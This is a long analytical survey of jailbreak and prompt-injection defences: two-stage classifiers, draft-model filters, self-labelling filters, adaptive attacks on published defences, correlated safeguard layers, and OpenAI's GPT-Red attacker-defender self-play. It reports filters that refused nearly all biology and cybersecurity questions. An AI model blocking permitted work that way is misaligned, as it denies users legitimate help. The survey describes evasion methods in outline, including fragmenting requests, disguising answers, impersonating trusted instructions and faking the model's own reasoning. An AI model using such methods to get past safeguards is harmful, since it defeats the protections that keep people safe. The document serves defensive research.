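Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty on the first-generation classifiers found one universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past those classifiers. Some attackers scattered the pieces of a request through a long, harmless text and had the model reassemble them. Others had the model answer in disguised language, which appeared harmless to a filter that checked only the answer.

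Two attacks that combined these tricks reduced Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a science test, from 74% to 49% with one attack and 32% with the other. Cunningham and colleagues don't find this loss very reassuring. The gap between the two attacks suggests that a better disguise could preserve more of the model's ability.

Their first remedy was an "exchange classifier", which judged each answer together with its prompt. A sentence about food flavourings means something different if the prompt used "food flavouring" as code for a chemical. The exchange classifier was harder to fool than the older pair of filters, but it cost 50% more to run.

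The second remedy was to filter in two stages. A classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because they lead to a second check instead of an immediate refusal.

In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe. The probe takes the model's internal representations of the text, multiplies each number in them by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harm. The model has already done nearly all of the computation, so the probe costs almost nothing. It uses a running average over neighbouring words, so that one alarming word doesn't condemn a harmless answer. About 5.5% of traffic scores high enough to go to the second stage, where a filter built from Claude Haiku 4.5 gives its own score, and

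final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × filter score.

A probe and a filter work better together than two ordinary filters do, because they tend to make different mistakes. The probe reads the internal state of the model it protects, while the filter reads only the text. Building a probe therefore requires access to the model's internals.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

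| System | Computing cost (older filters = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

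The final system needs about a fortieth of the computation that the exchange classifier does. Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. If the final system were no better than the oldest one, red-teamers would be expected to find about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding at most one. If it were no better than the exchange classifier, the expected number would be 1.75, and finding one or none would be unremarkable. The team also changed the questions and payments between some rounds. The final system seems about as hard to break as the exchange classifier and probably harder to break than the original filters.

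The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on 1 January 2026. That is 500 refusals per million requests, some of which were presumably justified. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the 0.38% of the year before. However, the older design had already improved and refused 0.073% in the newer comparison, so the change in design accounts for a drop of about a third. The two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one.

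No participant in 1,736 hours of red-teaming found a universal jailbreak for the final system, and the one high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours. This result calls for caution because a bounty only tests what participants can do in the time they choose to spend. Bounty hunters also found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version without a probe, but experts working outside the bounty found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

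### Filters on a released model

Anthropic uses such filters on Claude Fable 5, a model it considers dangerous. The jailbreak report that led to the model's suspension in June 2026 prompted Anthropic to retrain a filter on one technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new filter blocks that technique more than 99% of the time. The work took a little over two weeks, and the new filter interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often than the old one did.

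That result resembles the one for known attacks in the experiment by Peng and colleagues, where a filter trained on one technique became very good at stopping it. Anthropic gives no figure for altered versions, which were the harder test in that experiment. The increase in false alarms also illustrates that it is harder to keep refusals of harmless requests steady when the harmful behaviour closely resembles normal work, as it does in software security.

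Anthropic had already set the filters to block a wide band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin. It reasons that a minor jailbreak will then usually unlock only something inside the margin. For cybersecurity, Anthropic trains the filters to separate four groups of requests: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk work such as writing exploits for software flaws, lower-risk work such as finding flaws that other tools can already find, and plainly benign tasks such as debugging. The filters should stop the first two groups, and they also stop much of the third as a precaution.

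Outside testers ran into the margin immediately. When a filter blocked a request, a less capable Claude model answered in Fable 5's place. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on roughly 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's general index, mostly science questions, and that another testing firm, Vals AI, saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Blocking a whole subject makes a filter hard to jailbreak, but it also keeps people who work in that subject from using Fable 5 for it.

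Anthropic then narrowed the biology filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company had launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked. Over several weeks, it rewrote the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the filter. In its tests, biology requests went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Most of the benefit went to people with questions about health or schoolwork. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked because drug developers and weapon makers use the same knowledge.

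A filter can interrupt users less often without becoming more accurate if fewer things are forbidden. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of the company's coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity filters with the next release. Part of that reduction came from a policy change that allowed the model to search for software flaws, though not to write exploits for them.

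### Letting small models answer first

An input filter checks only the prompt, and a well-disguised prompt may look harmless until a model answers it. Checking the finished answer solves this, but only after the large model has used the compute to write it. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise in which very small models answer the prompt first, and unsafe answers from them serve as a warning. This uses transfer between models for defence.

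In their main tests, a draft model with 125 or 135 million parameters writes 20 short answers to each prompt. Llama Guard 2 checks each draft together with the prompt. If more than 15% of the drafts (at least four of the 20) are unsafe, the system refuses the request without passing it to the large model. The drafts are badly written, but this doesn't matter because the user doesn't see them.

A jailbreak doesn't have to work reliably on the small model for the method to be useful. Harmless prompts almost never led to unsafe drafts, so a prompt is suspicious even if only a modest share of its drafts are unsafe. One of the draft models, OPT-125M, never had refusal training, so its unsafe drafts reflect the request in the prompt more than a failed safeguard.

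With OPT-125M, the system missed 32.4% fewer attacks, averaged across two types, than Llama Guard 2 did when it read only the prompt. The reduction was 57% for the strings found by automatic search that Zou and colleagues introduced, but only 7.74% for AutoDAN's more readable prompts.

The difference matches how well each attack transfers to the draft model. Up to 88% of the searched strings that worked on a large model also worked on a draft model, depending on the pairing. For AutoDAN, the highest figure was 53%, and most pairings were below 20%. When an attack fails on the small model, its drafts are harmless, so the system has nothing to detect. Ciphers and complicated multi-step jailbreaks would probably cause the same problem, because a model this small can't follow them. Such attacks tend to need a capable target, so the method may be weakest for the most capable models.

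The system took between 0.4 and 1.4 seconds to reject an attack, while waiting for the full answer and then checking it took more than five minutes in the slowest case. The system also missed 17.38% fewer attacks on average than the check on the full answer, but this figure varied so widely that the average is not a reliable estimate for any one model or attack.

Accuracy on harmless prompts was 98%, the same as for Llama Guard 2 alone. This means about 20,000 false alarms per million harmless requests, at least 40 times the rate Anthropic reports for its filters on real traffic. The test prompts were ordinary writing, reasoning and general-knowledge tasks. They didn't include harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, where false alarms matter most and could be more common. A company could reduce false alarms by requiring more unsafe drafts before the system refuses, but the system would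 then miss more attacks.

Someone who knows about the draft models could also look for prompts that work on the large model but fail on the small ones. Cai and colleagues argue that this would be difficult because an automated search would have to work on both the large and small models at once, and these divide text into different units. But Cai and colleagues didn't try the attack, and an attacker who rewrites prompts in ordinary language, as PAIR does, wouldn't need the models to divide text the same way.

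## Why hardened models still fall to new attacks

Suppose an attacker has 20 jailbreak methods, and each works half the time. The developer trains the model on a catalogue that contains 18 of them, and those 18 stop working. The average success rate over the 20 methods falls from 50% to 5%. But an attacker who tries all 20 still succeeds 75% of the time, because the two remaining methods both fail only 25% of the time.

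### Average and worst-case protection

If the methods succeed with chances *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, independently of one another, then

average success = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

success of an attacker who tries them all = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

The two numbers behave very differently as the developer works through the list:

| Methods stopped | Average success | Success when the attacker tries all 20 |
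|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 25% | 99.9% |
| 15 | 12.5% | 96.9% |
| 18 | 5% | 75% |
| 19 | 2.5% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% |

The average success rate falls steadily, but the worst case hardly changes until the developer has blocked nearly every method. Real methods aren't fully independent. If the two surviving methods worked on the same half of requests, trying both would succeed only 50% of the time, which is still ten times the average.

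The average also gives all 20 methods equal weight, but once attackers learn which two still work, they drop the others. The success rate of real attempts then rises back towards 50%, even though the model hasn't changed.

Average protection is still useful, since many people who misuse a chatbot copy a ready-made jailbreak and give up if it fails. It is a much poorer guide to whether a model will stop someone who keeps looking for a jailbreak that works.

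The same safeguard can look strong or mediocre depending on the attack used to test it. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected model, using 100 harmful requests. Their first attacker, a search program that assembled prompts from stock sentences and kept the best ones, succeeded on 74% of requests with no safeguard and on 3% when an eight-billion-parameter filter checked the prompts and answers. Their second attacker, a language model that rewrote its own prompts, got past the same filter on 19% of requests with a thirtieth of the search budget. A developer who tested only against the first attacker would have underestimated the second's success rate by a factor of about six.

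Another safeguard was a linear probe, which reads the model's internal state. It separated harmful from harmless prompts well on ordinary text, with an AUROC of 0.93, but it blocked none of the attack prompts. The search had pushed their scores into the range the probe gave to harmless text. To do this, the search could check each candidate against the probe, which an outsider attacking a commercial service usually can't do. Still, the result shows that a good score on ordinary prompts is little evidence that a probe will catch prompts designed to evade it.

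### How a filter goes out of date

Attackers can defeat a filter without knowing it exists, by moving on to newer jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks came from archived copies of JailbreakChat, which supplied 76 distinct exploits. To imitate what people used on a given day, the team drew ten exploits at random. About half of the draws favoured exploits with the most votes, as a novice might choose, and the rest favoured those gaining votes fastest, as someone who follows the forums might. The team gave nearly every jailbreak a different payload so that a filter couldn't succeed by memorising the harmful requests.

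The team trained a three-billion-parameter filter on the first month of data and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, though it still caught more than 94% of them. This was a mild test because nobody in the data was trying to get around this particular filter.

To address this, they retrained the filter every week on its own labels. The current filter labels the week's prompts, the developer adds them to the training data as if every label were correct, and the next filter learns from the larger set. With the threshold set to block 0.1% of harmless prompts, this filter missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 4.2% for the filter that was never retrained. It did as well as a filter retrained each week on labels from people, without needing anyone to label the prompts.

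Self-labelling works when jailbreaks change slowly. If this week's jailbreaks resemble last week's, the old filter labels nearly all of them correctly, and the new filter learns the small differences. The method also needs an accurate first filter, because that filter's mistakes become training data. When the team began with one week of human-labelled data instead of a month, and allowed 1% false alarms, the self-trained filter missed 2.5% of jailbreaks. A filter that never retrained missed 2.0%, and one retrained on human labels missed 0.2%.

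The method fails against wholly new kinds of attack. Piet and colleagues tested two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak absent from their data: AutoDAN prompts and the near-gibberish strings introduced by Zou and colleagues. Among the prompts that produced a harmful answer, the self-trained filter caught only 10% of the AutoDAN prompts and 14% of the near-gibberish ones. Continued self-training could make this worse, since the filter would add most of the new attacks to its training data labelled as harmless.

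The team therefore built a second detector, called active monitoring, which ignores what a jailbreak looks like and tests what it does:

1. If a model's answer appears harmful, a language model separates the user's prompt into exploit and payload.
2. The system puts ten other harmful requests into the same exploit and sends them to a small model, Mistral 7B.
3. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system reports a universal jailbreak.

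Active monitoring caught 51% of the AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the searched strings that had produced harmful answers. Most of its misses came from the first step, because the language model had trouble finding the exploit when part of the prompt was nonsense. It caught 95.9% of the successful ordinary jailbreaks in the data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

This is a good way to find new entries for a catalogue, but like the rapid-response approach, it starts working only after somebody has obtained a harmful answer. It also misses jailbreaks written for a single request, because their exploits don't work with other payloads.

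### Attackers who respond to the defence

Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't know about the filter, whereas Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, assumed that attackers knew about the defence. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences. They used automated search, attacker models trained by reinforcement learning, and a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

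Most of the 12 defences were designed to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email or a web page. The victim is usually the model's user, while in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. The two problems are similar enough that developers use much the same defences for both.

| Kind of defence | Name | Success of the adaptive attack |
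|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for both |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on existing attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks the attacker doesn't know about | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
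| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Attack success rates against most of these defences were originally reported as near zero. The table can't be used to rank the defences because each was tested on the benchmark that suited it.

The three defences trained on existing attacks matter most for catalogues. Their developers generated attacks using rules and automatic search, then trained models to resist them, hoping the models would also resist attacks they hadn't seen. Circuit Breakers, the only one of the three aimed mainly at jailbreaks, failed on every HarmBench request. StruQ, which was meant to stop a hidden instruction from making the model print a chosen phrase, also failed every time.

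MetaSecAlign gives the cleanest comparison because both of its results come from the same benchmark of office-style tasks. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, while the adaptive attack, in which the attacker could read the result of a failed attempt and try something else, succeeded 96% of the time. The 2% figure was accurate for the fixed attacks but didn't predict the adaptive attack's success.

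Most of the successful attacks on these defences impersonated a more trusted source of instructions, which is an old trick. The training had only taught the models to resist particular forms of it.

Nasr and colleagues point out that researchers who study image classifiers learned years ago that training a classifier on a fixed set of doctored images gave little protection against new ones. Protection improved only when training generated new attacks against the current version of the classifier at every step, and even then it covered only the kinds of attack the training procedure could generate.

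The attackers in this study had advantages that an ordinary user lacks. The reinforcement-learning attacker made 160 attempts per example, in 32 sessions of five, and learned from the results. The attack on the filters had access to each filter's confidence score. A company that watches for suspicious accounts might have stopped either one early. The team deliberately ignored such practical limits because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, and they argue that a defence isn't secure if it can be broken with a day's work on rented hardware. That standard is reasonable for a defence presented as a solution to the problem, but less so for one meant only to slow attackers down while other safeguards catch them.

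The study shows that a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed list is very weak evidence of security. Even the automated search understated the problem. It succeeded in 69% of a selected group of scenarios, while the people in the competition together succeeded in all of them. The study does not show that every safeguard fails this easily, because several of the 12 it tested were research prototypes, most of the filters were small, and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers were not included.

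### Why more layers help less than expected

A developer might respond by stacking several imperfect safeguards. If two filters each miss 20% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4%. When the mistakes are correlated, the share that gets past both is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates and *r* is the correlation between the misses. With a correlation of 0.5, the share rises from 4% to 12%. The second filter still helps, but it blocks only two fifths of what the first one misses, where the simple calculation promised four fifths.

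Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the seven safeguards they tested tended to fail on the same harmful requests. Much of the overlap arose because some requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever the safeguard. When the researchers ran the same attack twice with no safeguard, the two runs succeeded on many of the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the designs share a flaw, but it also doesn't support the assumption that different designs fail independently.

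They also attacked the whole stack at once. In every comparison precise enough to be informative, more attacks got through than the separate measurements had implied. The stack also wrongly refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% implied by those measurements.

Developers can try to make the layers less alike. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the company trains the model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers so that their failures overlap less. This approach still needs to be tested against attacks on the full system, because an adaptive attacker will look for prompts that get past every layer.

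### Do new jailbreaks reuse old parts?

How well a catalogue protects against future attacks depends on how new those attacks are. A developer who has trained a model on many combinations of known personas and encodings may block another such combination on the day it appears, but the catalogue has no similar examples for a jailbreak that relies on an unknown trick.

Many jailbreaks combine known techniques. Annotators gave most of the attempts analysed in *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) more than one label. Role play was the most common technique in the combined attacks, appearing 331 times. Some of the 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* also combined several techniques. Most of the 28 came from bug-bounty participants and government testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. Nineteen used ciphers, and the others used techniques such as role play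 and strings found by search.

Timm and colleagues tested recombination directly by building the jailbreaks for FAR.AI's leaderboard from combinations of techniques drawn largely from public sources. The expert who assembled 500 of the combinations repeatedly used a small group of effective techniques, while the random combinations included many techniques that made no difference or even lowered the success rate. The expert's attacks were stronger, but both approaches exposed the same weaknesses. Across ten pairings of a model with a field of harm, the expert and random success rates ranked the pairings almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93.

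These results favour catalogues that store techniques separately over those that store only finished prompts. The techniques can be combined in far too many ways to collect from users' attempts alone, but a developer with a list of them can generate combinations and train on those. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,500 combinations in the test, which suggests that a company can defend against this kind of recombination fairly well, whether by training, filters or both.

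Fixing one subject at a time seems to work less well. Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks for biology among the expert's combinations, and its successor, Grok 4.5, had none. In each of the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. The developer may have trained the model to be stricter about biology without making it better at resisting the jailbreak techniques.

*WILDTEAMING at Scale*, however, reports that the most common tactics in its chat logs make up only a small fraction of the total. Attackers also use many rarer tricks besides the familiar personas and coded language. A catalogue will always miss some of these, and an attacker needs only one that the developer has overlooked.

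Whether a jailbreak counts as new also depends on the labels. The scheme that Maple and colleagues use for single-message jailbreaks has only 17 mechanisms at its most detailed level, so almost any new prompt will look like a variant of an old one. But labelling a prompt "an encoding" may not help a filter that has never encountered that encoding. In the rapid-response experiment, even modest changes to known attacks made most defences noticeably weaker.

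None of these studies ran the most direct test, which would be to fix a list of tactics on one date, label every jailbreak that appears afterwards, and count how many don't fit the list. Weekly self-labelling worked on the 2023 data, which suggests that few human-written universal jailbreaks that year would have needed a new label. The same filter failed on machine-made attacks, which suggests that this could change quickly if attackers adopted different tools.

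### Training against an attacker that keeps learning

At least one recent attack appears to have been new. An attacker model at OpenAI planted text that imitated the target model's private reasoning, and the target treated that text as its own reasoning. OpenAI considers this an original discovery, although another team found it at around the same time.

The attacker model was an early version of GPT-Red, which OpenAI presented in July 2026. GPT-Red is meant to replace a fixed set of attacks with an opponent that improves during training. The paper, *GPT-Red*, argues that attack sets written by people, generated by ordinary models or collected from real incidents are all too small. A model soon overfits them, which means it learns to recognise their particular patterns but stays vulnerable to attacks with different ones.

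OpenAI's alternative is self-play, in which an attacker and a defender train against each other. Take an assistant whose job is to summarise a user's emails. One round of training would go roughly like this:

1. The system picks the task, a defender model, and a goal for the attacker, such as making the assistant send a private file to a stranger. It lets the attacker rewrite one email.
2. The attacker drafts an email, tries it on the defender, studies the response and revises. It can repeat this many times before submitting a final version.
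3. Automatic checks reject the attack if it changes anything that a real outsider couldn't control. A rejected attack earns nothing.
4. The defender reads the final email and carries on with its task.
5. The attacker earns a reward if the file goes out. The defender earns one if it ignores the hidden instruction and also finishes the summary.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models, and the next round begins.

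The defender has to finish the summary because otherwise it could avoid every attack by refusing to read email. The repeated trials in the second step also matter. In one experiment, an attacker that revised its prompt after each response succeeded more often than one that made the same number of unrelated attempts.

During training, the attacker's success rate rises when it discovers a strategy and falls when the defender learns to resist it, which pushes the attacker to look for another. Crude attempts to override the model's instructions appeared early, and attacks that imitated private reasoning came only later. In a controlled comparison, OpenAI trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: an ordinary model that didn't learn, the same model able to test and revise its attacks, and an attacker trained by self-play. Training against the self-play attacker produced the most robust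 defender and did so fastest.

Both the attacker and the defender need to be trained. When OpenAI trained only the attacker, that model became good at breaking the defender it had practised on but worse at breaking others, and it was more likely to repeat itself.

A single defender causes a similar problem even when it learns. OpenAI's early attackers often settled on a narrow class of attack, as the small attackers in Tava's experiments did. Training against many defenders with different strengths fixed this. Suppose each of three defenders has one weakness that the others lack, and an attacker can exploit that weakness 90% of the time. An attacker that faces only the first defender can earn nearly the maximum reward with one trick. Against all three, the same trick works only 30% of the time on average. To get back to 90%, the attacker has to learn all three tricks and work out which defender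 it is facing.

OpenAI trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders. Attacks that worked on one defender did not always work on the other eight, so the attacker had evidently learned to tailor its attacks to each defender. This variety also makes the attacker more useful for training, because the next model practises against more than one kind of attack.

### What GPT-5.6 gained

GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, according to OpenAI's shorter post, also titled *GPT-Red*. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6.

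To test the result, the company ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and saved the stronger half for the test. It also held back one set of tasks from each area and all of agentic coding, in which the model works on software by itself. GPT-5.6 ended up resisting between just over 50% and 89% of the held-out attacks, depending on the set. That is a real gain on attacks chosen to be difficult, but close to half of the attacks in the worst set still worked.

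OpenAI also had GPT-Red return to the competition scenarios and write new attacks for each recent model. GPT-Red's average success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%. When OpenAI replayed the original attacks written by people, none succeeded except one that the automatic grader had marked wrongly. The success rate of attacks that imitate private reasoning fell from about 95% on GPT-5.1 to about 4% on GPT-5.6. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 did not lose general ability or refuse legitimate requests more often.

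OpenAI reports its lowest failure rate for direct injections, where a user tries to override higher-priority instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's attempts. This is an average over attempts, so it has the same weakness as the 5% in the opening example. If the attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 of them would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. Success would be harder in a real product, where the model is surrounded by safeguards that these tests left out.

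A more basic doubt is that GPT-5.6 may have learned the habits of one very good attacker, since GPT-Red produced the attacks for training and most of those for testing. The replayed human attacks are only a partial check, because people wrote them to target other models. OpenAI acknowledges that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't produce. More convincing evidence would come from skilled people, or a separately trained attacker model, attacking GPT-5.6 directly.

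### Why the result doesn't yet carry over to jailbreaks

GPT-Red's successes are mostly in prompt injection. Its training also included jailbreaks, in single messages and over several turns, but *GPT-Red* states that it was trained less on jailbreaks, long conversations and images than on other attacks.

GPT-5.6 Sol is better than earlier models at resisting prompt injections, but not noticeably better at resisting jailbreaks. In a test of injections hidden in search results and the output of other tools, GPT-5.4 resisted 69.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 91.0%. In the same jailbreak test, OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol about as robust as GPT-5.5. That test is demanding because the attackers adapt over a conversation and it reports the worst case instead of the average. OpenAI warns that the jailbreak results are preliminary and vary more as the attacker's budget grows.

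In biology, the model's own refusals became slightly weaker from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of safe responses to the most serious requests fell from 95.8% to 94.3%, while the share of harmless biology requests that the model answered rose from 91.7% to 98.9%. That may be a sensible trade if separate classifiers catch the extra failures, as OpenAI intends. The company also ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 graphics chip.

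Jailbreaks may also be harder to practise on. A simple program can check whether an attack made an assistant send a file or reveal a code number. But a jailbreak succeeds only if the answer is harmful and useful, so another model has to judge it, and an attacker model can learn to fool the judge. OpenAI added two checks against this. One rejects attacks that already contain the harmful information and only ask for it in another form, and the other rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

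Most people who build public catalogues also can't use this method. GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and its training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's main products. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal because of its capabilities. A small model in the same role would face the capability gap. As the defender became more capable than the attacker, the attacks would succeed less often and the defender would have little left to learn from them.

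*Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, a 2025 conference paper and one of the smaller attempts with jailbreaks, also trains an attacker and a defender against each other. Before training, the team used GPT-4o to extract the main ideas from a large collection of jailbreak papers and gave those ideas to the attacker. After the first round of training, the attacker succeeded 73% of the time on a model already hardened against jailbreaks, and its attacks worked 57% of the time on a second hardened model. Starting from known attacks helps because an attacker that never succeeds earns no reward and has nothing to learn from.
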